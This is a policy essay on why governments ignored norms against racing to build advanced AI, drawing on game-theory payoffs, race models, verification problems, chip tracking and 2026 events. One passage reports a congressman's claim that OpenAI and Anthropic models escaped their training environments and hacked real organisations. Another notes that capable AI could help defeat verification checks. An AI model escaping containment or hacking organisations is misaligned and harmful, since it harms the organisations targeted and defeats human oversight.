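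The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), contains the request to governments that Principle 5 lacked. The participants asked governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared means such as verification. They also wanted a treaty against the reckless use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons.

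In 2017, Principle 22 required "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that develop better versions of themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement, but did not make anyone responsible for those measures. The Rome participants later addressed organisations and governments directly, writing that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor and halt it.

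In September, two months later, Clarke reported no response from any state. She quoted Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who thought the declaration's value would depend on governments turning it into rules. Two months is too short to judge the declaration. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which AI developers and executives published at the end of July, also contained a request to a government.

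Serving officials did attend a meeting on AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons in California on 8 and 9 April 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) reports over 100 participants, some of them from foreign ministries, US national laboratories and leading AI companies. The center's programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from the Swiss foreign ministry, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as several former senior US officials. It lists no speakers from Chinese or Russian institutions, though two Stanford experts were there to cover those countries.

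The conference's secretariat, not the attending governments, adopted seven principles that June. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published them in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. They are separate from the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. The seven principles include human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release. None concerns racing to build advanced AI.

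This meeting has had the warmest official response of the three efforts. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that "multiple states" and several leading AI companies have endorsed the need to continue the process. They do not name the states, and agreeing that talks should continue commits a government to very little. A second meeting is due in April 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute as a partner. Inviting officials may have helped the organisers, but so may asking for less than the Rome participants did.

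### What governments do when they are present

Governments have been willing to take part in scientific work on AI safety. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a 2025 conference hosted by Singapore at which over 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on research priorities. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), although independent experts decided its content. A government can support either project without agreeing to slow its own AI industry.

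Governments have been less helpful when negotiating commitments. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Shaw and colleagues, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft final document and then failed to agree on a final document. Governments' priorities may also differ from those of other participants. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that in six months of consultations before a 2026 international session on AI, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own AI abilities. Most other groups put safety first.

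If ministries had helped to write the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, they would probably have softened or removed the ones on racing. When governments agreed a text at the OECD two years later, it contained no such principle. Researchers may have been able to state the norm only because officials were not involved.

Some governments do back the norm against autonomous weapons. In September 2026, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York with the Future of Life Institute and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These governments have a stake in the norm, but the CCW operates by consensus, so any member state can still block the talks there.

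## Was the danger too remote for politicians to act on?

Governments may have ignored the norms against racing because hardly anyone they answered to was worried about a race. In 2017 the harm from a race to build advanced AI was uncertain and seemed decades away, and it had no victims who could complain. Fallout from nuclear tests, by contrast, was reaching children's teeth while governments were still testing. A minister who held back the country's AI companies would have angered investors at once, and voters would never have noticed the disaster the policy prevented.

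Von Hippel, the physicist who called the 1963 test ban an environmental treaty, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima in November 2025 that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists "if the public is engaged". One of his examples was the early 1980s movement to freeze the nuclear arms race. President Reagan's administration had proposed 10,000 accurate new warheads, and frightened Americans protested in New York in June 1982. In von Hippel's account, Reagan first responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan that scientists criticised as ineffective and counterproductive, and did not decide to try disarmament until 1986 and 1987. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, regarded the Western protesters as allies. The two countries signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and one on long-range weapons in 1991.

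The freeze movement is a closer parallel to the AI appeals than the protests over fallout, because its members objected to the race itself. It also suggests that public alarm can force a response without determining what it will be, since Reagan first responded with a new weapons programme. Von Hippel drew his examples from campaigns that ended in treaties, but the Göttingen physicists also got plenty of attention, and Adenauer still won an absolute majority five months after their declaration.

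For AI, it matters who was paying attention and to what. A parliament can hold frequent debates about AI and jobs, or about self-driving cars, without asking whether competition leads companies to skip safety tests. Officials can also be more or less worried about a danger than voters are.

### What officials thought in 2016 and 2017

Three months before the Asilomar conference on AI, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The technology committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which produced the report, agreed with private-sector experts that general AI, its term for AGI, was at least decades away. The council coordinates science policy across the US government, and its members on AI came from the Department of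 Defense, the CIA and many other agencies.

The committee argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were correct. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks it could already see, and fund research on the more distant ones. This is a good argument for safety research, which is useful either way, but it does not work for race avoidance. A government that makes its laboratories wait for safety tests while a foreign rival carries on may prevent a disaster if the fears are correct, but its country loses money and standing for nothing if they are wrong. The decision therefore depends on whether the fears are correct, a question the committee set aside. The committee could have replied that nobody needed to slow down yet in 2016.

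President Obama took a similar view in an interview with Wired that month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes him at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. If general AI did appear on the horizon in three or five decades, he expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and deal with it. He mentioned having spoken to Elon Musk and others who were worried, so he had heard the warning but did not think it was urgent.

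His successor's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, was more dismissive. On 24 March 2017 Axios' executive editor asked him about AI taking people's jobs. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) reports that he replied that it was "not even on our radar screen" and 50 to 100 years away. Scripps News reports that the interviewer had suggested seven years. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared Mnuchin's view to climate change denial.

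Fortune (2017) defended Mnuchin based on the video, arguing that he had clearly meant human-like general intelligence, which many experts did think was at least 50 years away. If he meant automation in general, then even the most widely discussed effect of AI did not worry him. If he meant general AI, he expected the subject of Principle 23 to arrive long after everyone then in government had left. Either way, his answer is only indirect evidence about racing, because nobody asked him about it. He also ran the Treasury, so his remarks reveal little about what defence officials thought.

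Defence officials did not regard autonomous weapons as remote. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the United States had used some autonomy in weapons for decades, and that its agencies were writing a single policy on autonomous weapons. The United States was also taking part in the international talks about them. Walsh told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that the military arms race involved "stupid AI", which could not tell soldiers from civilians. People could worry about such weapons without believing in superintelligence. Remoteness may therefore explain why governments ignored the norm against racing to build advanced AI, but it is a poor explanation for their response on weapons.

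Legislators were also becoming much more interested in AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) counted US congressional bills, committee reports and research reports that used an AI keyword. It found more than ten times as many in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 as in earlier ones. Mentions of AI in the British and Canadian parliaments rose from very few before 2016 to a peak in 2018.

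These increases started from almost nothing. Only five witnesses on AI appeared at congressional hearings in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A keyword count also gives a bill on driverless cars the same weight as a warning about an arms race. The counts show that legislators had noticed AI, but not whether many had noticed the problem of racing.

### What the public thought

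News coverage gave voters little reason to think about an arms race. The AI Index examined online articles about AI in 65 languages from the start of 2017 to mid-2019. It found that 17.7 per cent mentioned jobs or unemployment, 2.4 per cent mentioned bias, and 0.99 per cent mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons. The Index did not count articles about companies or countries racing to build advanced AI.

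The best evidence on public opinion comes from Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for which YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. The median respondent thought there was a 54 per cent chance that, by 2028, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. AI researchers in an earlier survey did not expect a 50 per cent chance until 2061, though that survey used a somewhat stricter definition. The public thought advanced AI was much closer than the experts or the White House did.

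Yet respondents rated harm from AI in the next ten years among the less likely and less severe of 15 global risks, well below cyber attacks and natural disasters. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the average American may not have seen AI as a serious global risk, or may have expected the serious harm to come later. Answers to another question give some support to the second explanation. Asked about the long-run effect of advanced machine intelligence, 34 per cent expected it to be bad for humanity, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26 per cent expected it to be good.

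The survey also covered 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places a US-China arms race in the middle group. Respondents thought it less likely to affect many people than privacy violations, surveillance, cyber attacks or online manipulation, all of which the media were covering heavily at the time. They rated all 13 problems at least somewhat important, but these ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that the problems were already on people's minds. People often call a problem important when a pollster describes it, even if they had never thought about it before.

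An experiment within the survey comes closest to measuring public support for restraint. Zhang and Dafoe told all the respondents that, in the view of leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read one of three short articles. The first contained an argument for staying ahead of China, the second quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then rated two policies:

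- investing more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the race worse
- working hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and many saw no conflict between them. The article quoting Musk slightly reduced support for military investment, and the other two made no clear difference. A politician who looked at these results in 2018 would have found that voters might tolerate an agreement with China, but that few were likely to punish anyone for failing to seek one. Zhang and Dafoe observed that public opinion had so far had little influence on the debate about AI policy, which fits the salience explanation well.

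### Experts who disagreed

Experts gave officials conflicting answers about how urgent the problem was. The White House received 161 submissions before it published its 2016 report, and MIRI reprinted extracts from some of them. Stephen Smith wrote on behalf of AAAI, the field's main professional association, that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He did not want "false perceptions of threat" to hold back research. Sven Koenig, writing for another association of AI specialists, said superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. But Manuel Beltran, an engineer at Boeing, thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

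Several of those most concerned about advanced AI asked for research. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to publicise the danger, recommended four technical topics, including how to ensure people can interrupt an AI system. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values. Smith did warn of an "arms race" and proposed that the government consider limits on speed, but his example was automated trading in financial markets.

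In one submission, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, used the Future of Life Institute's words to argue against slowing down. He accurately quoted the institute's view that humanity was in a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it, and that the best way to win was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". He then argued that the government should avoid endangering progress in AI. In 2016 an official could reasonably have concluded that the organisers of the open letters wanted more safety research and no restraint on civilian AI.

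The signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles also disagreed among themselves. Dan Weld, who was uneasy about the principle against assuming limits on future AI, told the Future of Life Institute that fear of superhuman AI was a distraction. He was far more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported the principle. He argued that researchers should assume AI would become as capable as possible, because they would lose nothing by preparing for the worst and being wrong. Like the White House committee's argument, his supports safety research but not restraint.

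The two men disagreed about how urgent the danger was, but neither objected to the principles on racing. Their disagreement gave busy officials a respectable reason to wait. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because experts also disagreed about how to make AI fair or transparent, and governments still adopted principles on fairness and transparency.

Experts can get legislators' attention by approaching them directly. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment with American state legislators. Sending them expert information about AI policy raised their engagement by 28 per cent compared with a control group, and sending them stories raised it by 34 per cent. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Engagement is much less than a vote, and state legislators do not decide national strategy, but the result suggests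 that politicians paid some attention to ethical arguments about AI.

### What happened when attention rose

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made advanced AI a subject of everyday conversation. If remoteness had been the main obstacle, governments should have become more willing to accept restraint as the danger seemed to come closer.

Politicians did at first move towards acting on the danger. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which accepted that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Seven years earlier the White House had treated such fears as speculation that should barely affect policy, so political leaders were now taking them much more seriously. The governments promised to cooperate on identifying risks and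 to support scientific research on safety, but the declaration did not mention a race or commit them to avoiding one.

Politicians' attention to AI continued to grow. Stanford HAI counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, more than nine times the figure for 2016. American states passed one law on AI in 2016 and 131 in 2024. Stanford HAI also found that the number of witnesses testifying about AI at congressional hearings had risen from five to 102 by 2025. Industry's share of witnesses had almost tripled to 37 per cent, while academics made up only 15 per cent. Researchers therefore had to compete for politicians' attention with the companies they wanted to restrain.

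Some of the new laws came close to what the researchers had wanted. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. These duties serve part of the aim of Principle 5 by making it harder for companies to cut corners in secret, but they do not require companies to cooperate or slow down.

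When Congress paid attention to the AI race, it was mostly concerned with winning. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as the dominant concern about AI in Congress, where the debate two years earlier had been "far more fear-based". R Street is a free-market think tank and has reasons to describe calls for regulation as fear. But the federal government had moved the same way, issuing an executive order in January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The following month the United States and Britain, which had both signed the Bletchley declaration, refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported.

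In 2026 people inside the AI companies directly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July. They were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, which is a smaller request than an actual slowdown.

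By then the danger had also become easier to see. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, endorsed the letter and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic models had recently escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. He called for mandatory rules, especially on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, and added that America "must lead the way in AI innovation" (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

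Other members of Congress focused on narrower problems. In May, members asked the national cyber director to coordinate the reporting of software flaws that AI systems were finding in large numbers, in a letter released by Rep. Latta's office (2026). In August, senators wrote to the administration about access to advanced models. They wanted a law to govern how officials evaluate these models, and they wrote that the process should be "competitiveness-enhancing" (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). In both letters, members paid close attention to the risks of advanced AI and looked for ways to manage them while American companies kept developing it.

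The heads of the leading companies then took up the argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. On 23 September, according to the Associated Press, the two men briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, which gave them a public platform unlike any the Pugwash scientists had.

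President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in September 2026. On 29 September, the day he and six technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Axios reported that month that the US government had also agreed with China to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. Attention to the danger had led to talks and voluntary promises, but not to an American commitment to slow down. A lack of attention can't explain the president's refusal, because he was responding to the request in public.

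Polls suggest he had little reason to fear the voters. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, published in July 2026, found that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's picture of a race for dominance. Anxiety about AI is also common. In a 2025 international survey reported by Stanford HAI, 52 per cent said AI products made them nervous, while 59 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks.

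Wanting to lead is compatible with wanting safety tests, just as many Americans in 2018 supported both military investment and cooperation with China. Pew's question about leadership did not cover whether people would accept a slower pace if China did too. A defender of the salience explanation could therefore say that the public has still not engaged with the danger of racing as it once did with fallout, so the conditions von Hippel described have yet to be met. The defender could also point out that the 1987 treaty came five years after the freeze movement's march in New York, while Amodei's essay is less than a month old.

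## Did the norms fail because nothing enforced them?

None of the six AI texts included a penalty or a way to check compliance. This helps explain why someone might break the norms against racing, but it is a weaker explanation for why governments never adopted them. States can adopt a rule that nobody enforces, as many did with the biological weapons ban. They may even accept a rule more readily if there is no penalty for breaking it.

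A lack of enforcement can still prevent adoption if a rule is worth following only when a rival follows it too. A government that makes companies explain their AI systems' decisions protects its own citizens whatever other governments do, but one that makes companies slow down may just give a foreign competitor the lead. If it can't tell whether its rival has also slowed down, it has a good reason to refuse to adopt the rule.

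### Two states deciding whether to race

Suppose each of two states can either race to build advanced AI or hold back. The numbers below are invented and stand for how much a state values each outcome.

| Outcome | Racing alone pays well | Racing alone pays less |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
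| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

When racing alone yields 4, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, it gets 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gets 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a state certain that its rival will hold back gains by racing.

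Suppose the two states agree to hold back. If one of them secretly races, there is a probability p that the other detects it and imposes a penalty of F. Racing alone then has an average payoff of 4 − pF, and holding back has a payoff of 3. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as pF is at least 1. If detection is certain, a penalty of 1 is enough, and if detection is impossible, no penalty is large enough. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to be at least 10, more than twice the largest payoff in the table.

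A government can work this out before it signs. If pF is below 1, it should expect its rival to race. Keeping the agreement would then get it 1, whereas it could get 2 without an agreement. It will therefore refuse to sign, or sign without intending to comply.

The result changes if racing alone is worth only 2.5. A government might value it this low if it thought a rushed system could harm the country that built it, or that its rival would soon catch up. Holding back is now the better response to a rival that holds back, since 3 is more than 2.5, so mutual restraint is stable without any penalty. But racing is still the better response to a rival that races, because 2 is more than 1.

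The choice now depends on t, the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back has an expected value of 3t + 1(1 − t), or 1 + 2t. Racing has an expected value of 2.5t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + 0.5t. Holding back is better when t is greater than two-thirds, so each state has to be fairly confident, but not certain, that the other will hold back.

Whether the norms needed enforcement depends on how much governments thought they could gain by racing while others did not. Only an agreement with checks and penalties could have held them back if they expected a large gain, but unofficial talks like Pugwash might have given them enough confidence in each other to hold back if they expected a small one.

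### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race without any agreement or penalties. Several teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, between 0 and 1. At 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

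In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and capability ranges from 0 to μ, a team that reduces its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is about seε/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is above 1.

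With two teams, maximum enmity and μ set to 1, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, which rises to 80 per cent with five teams. If enmity between two teams falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. The model includes no punishment, so this result supports the idea that better relations can sometimes replace enforcement.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This complicates verification, because inspectors checking that a laboratory is keeping an agreement may also discover how close it is to winning. However, the model doesn't include an agreement to verify, so it doesn't show that inspections would do more harm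 than good. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other.

Three researchers at OpenAI later gave a general version of the trust calculation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assumed that a company will cooperate if it expects to gain more that way, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely:

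- high trust that the other side will cooperate
- large gains when both sides cooperate
- small losses for a side that cooperates alone
- small gains for a side that exploits the other's cooperation
- large losses when neither side cooperates.

A penalty encourages restraint by making it less profitable to exploit a rival. Askell and colleagues identified four other factors that governments and companies can use to encourage restraint without a penalty. They also pointed out that real races involve many decisions over time, which makes cooperation easier because each side can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

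Their paper is about companies, and they used "cooperation" to mean keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level. Companies could do that and still compete hard on everything else, as they could under Principle 5. The authors also accepted that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly. States would have the same difficulty with each other, and no government has authority over them to decide whether one has kept an agreement.

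Askell and colleagues give an example of why penalties may matter. The American nuclear power and chemical industries both regulate themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and a programme called Responsible Care, respectively. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose serious sanctions. The biologists' 1975 rules had similar support from the agency that funded much of their research.

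### Do codes work without sanctions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) updated its code of ethics, the best-known professional code in computing, in 2018. That year, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer, then decided what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work. Another was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests.

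The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals.

This is modest evidence that a code has little effect by itself. The sample was small, and the experiment measured what people said they would do. The control group had also just read that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal. Some situations left little room for improvement, such as the one in which only one of the 63 students chose to take the data home. McNamara and colleagues did not test a code with penalties, so their result can't show that penalties would have helped. They also noted that several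 earlier studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

The 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal in response to a follow-up question were less willing than the others to write the cheating software, and none chose to. The scandal, which cost Volkswagen billions of dollars, may have influenced them more than the code of ethics did. But the researchers had not randomly assigned students to know about the scandal, so those who remembered it may already have cared more about ethics.

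*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have had a real influence. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a legal duty to act in their interest, whereas AI developers answer mainly to companies and their shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into everyday practice, and sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but software developers in most countries need no licence, and a member expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery can keep working.

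Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. He also cites the ACM experiment, so his argument is not fully independent of it.

He also suggests that unenforced codes could make governments less likely to adopt the norms in them. A company that signs a code gives up nothing and immediately looks more trustworthy, and politicians can then cite its promise as a reason not to pass a law. This might have happened with Principle 5, but the British government made no such argument in its 2018 reply to the Lords committee.

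Nothing enforced the general principles either when researchers published them, yet governments adopted similar principles on safety and transparency, and the European Union later added fines. Missing enforcement in the original texts therefore can't explain why governments treated the norms against racing differently. The difference makes more sense if the obstacle was checking a foreign rival, since a government can inspect and fine companies in its own market but can't inspect or fine a rival's military laboratory.

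### Why AI is hard to inspect

States can most easily verify compliance with an agreement on a technology when they can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Verification is also easier when the technology has few uses, because inspectors then see little that is unrelated to the agreement.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets looked different from a distance, because the military kept its missiles in hardened silos while the larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, which left more room for an agreement.

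Nuclear power and weapons programmes are hard to tell apart, as Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants recognised in 1946. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's army or economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants, but they also recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. States accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

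Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which began in the late 1970s, had both problems. Many ordinary spacecraft can destroy a satellite, and the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much about American space systems. The two sides never reached an agreement.

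AI most resembles the anti-satellite case. An army and a supermarket could use almost the same system to plan deliveries, and a software update could let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets. An inspector would have to examine the software closely to tell the difference, and would learn much about the owner's other products or weapons in the process. According to the London think tank Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves.

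Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, make a similar point about measurement in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they write, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard. Methods for studying what happens inside AI systems cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

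States could instead agree on how they use AI, for example by promising not to let it attack certain targets. Other countries can observe an attack more easily than they can observe a program, but by then the damage has been done. Such an agreement might help with autonomous weapons, but it would do little about a race to build advanced AI, where the danger comes from the development itself.

### Could states count chips instead?

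Recent proposals avoid some of these problems by relying on hardware checks. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara suggests that governments could track these chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. He adds that stopping the spread of dangerous AI would still be difficult, because many systems are easy to copy once built.

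*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how such an agreement might work. The parties would set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. They would then verify all computing power above that threshold, using methods such as chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls. In the two-state example, this would raise p, the chance of detecting a state that races.

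Secret data centres could be hard to find, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves. It also warns that highly capable AI might help a state defeat the checks, and lists methods that researchers need to start developing early. Inspectors who have counted a country's chips know how much it could do with them, but they still have to find out which programs it is running, because the same hardware can run many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls these programs workloads.

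These proposals make the verification problem look less hopeless, but they do not yet solve it. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections of the kind China has raised. It also excludes ordinary consumer chips, which might be enough to run an autonomous weapon. Counting chips can help enforce a limit on how much computing power a laboratory uses, but it would not show whether the laboratory had skipped its safety tests, which was the concern of Principle 5.

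The proposals also came too late to help a government that was considering the norms in 2018. Russell and colleagues had listed verification among their research questions by 2016, but they had not offered a method. An official who wanted to avoid a race could reasonably have concluded that nobody knew how to check whether a rival was complying.

There is little evidence, though, that governments considered an agreement seriously enough to conclude that it couldn't be verified. States that want an agreement but can't verify it usually argue about verification, as the superpowers did for years over how many inspections a test ban needed. By 2018 no major power was arguing about how to verify limits on racing to build advanced AI. Officials may have privately dismissed such limits as impossible to check, but a government that wanted mutual restraint and lacked only a way to verify it would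 probably have asked someone to look for one.

### A withdrawn pledge and a voluntary accord

A case from 2026 shows how promises without enforcement can work in practice. In February Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous AI. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

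The new condition fits the race models closely. A company with a large lead can pause alone for a while and still be ahead, so it loses little. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is, up to full safety. Anthropic's original promise applied even when a pause would have let a rival overtake it.

Anthropic had made the promise alone, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement, as OpenAI did with its rule on assisting a rival. A penalty might have stopped Anthropic from changing its policy, but a penalty on one company would have left its competitors free to continue. Anthropic needed some assurance that they would pause too. Eoin McNamara describes a Cold War strategy in which one power restrains itself voluntarily and persists in the hope that others will reciprocate. Anthropic's change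 suggests it was no longer willing to take that risk when its rivals were close behind.

The other event was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development" (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month, but no court can enforce it.

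The accord is further evidence that a government may adopt a text even if nothing enforces it. The lack of enforcement may even have made the accord easier to sign, though we can't know whether the companies would have accepted legal penalties. An auditor could make it more likely that somebody notices when a company skips a safety test, which would serve the aim of Principle 5. In the terms of the two-state example, an auditor would raise p, but F would still equal the damage to the company's reputation. No Chinese company signed, so an American company that slowed down because of the accord would still not know whether its Chinese rivals were doing the same.

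## Did national interest rule the norms out?

The leading states saw AI as a source of wealth and military power, so holding back looked to them like accepting a loss. This is the simplest explanation of why the norms against racing did not bind governments, and it closely fits the fact that governments took up some norms and not others. Rules on transparency or accountability required no such loss, and might even have helped a country sell its AI products abroad.

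Evidence of whether a state asked for inspections can separate this explanation from a lack of enforcement. A state that wants an agreement but distrusts its rival has a reason to ask for them. In the example of two states deciding whether to race, both did better if both held back, but a state confident of winning may value a race at 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. It would then refuse even an agreement with perfect inspections, so it would have no reason to ask for them.

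### What governments wanted from AI

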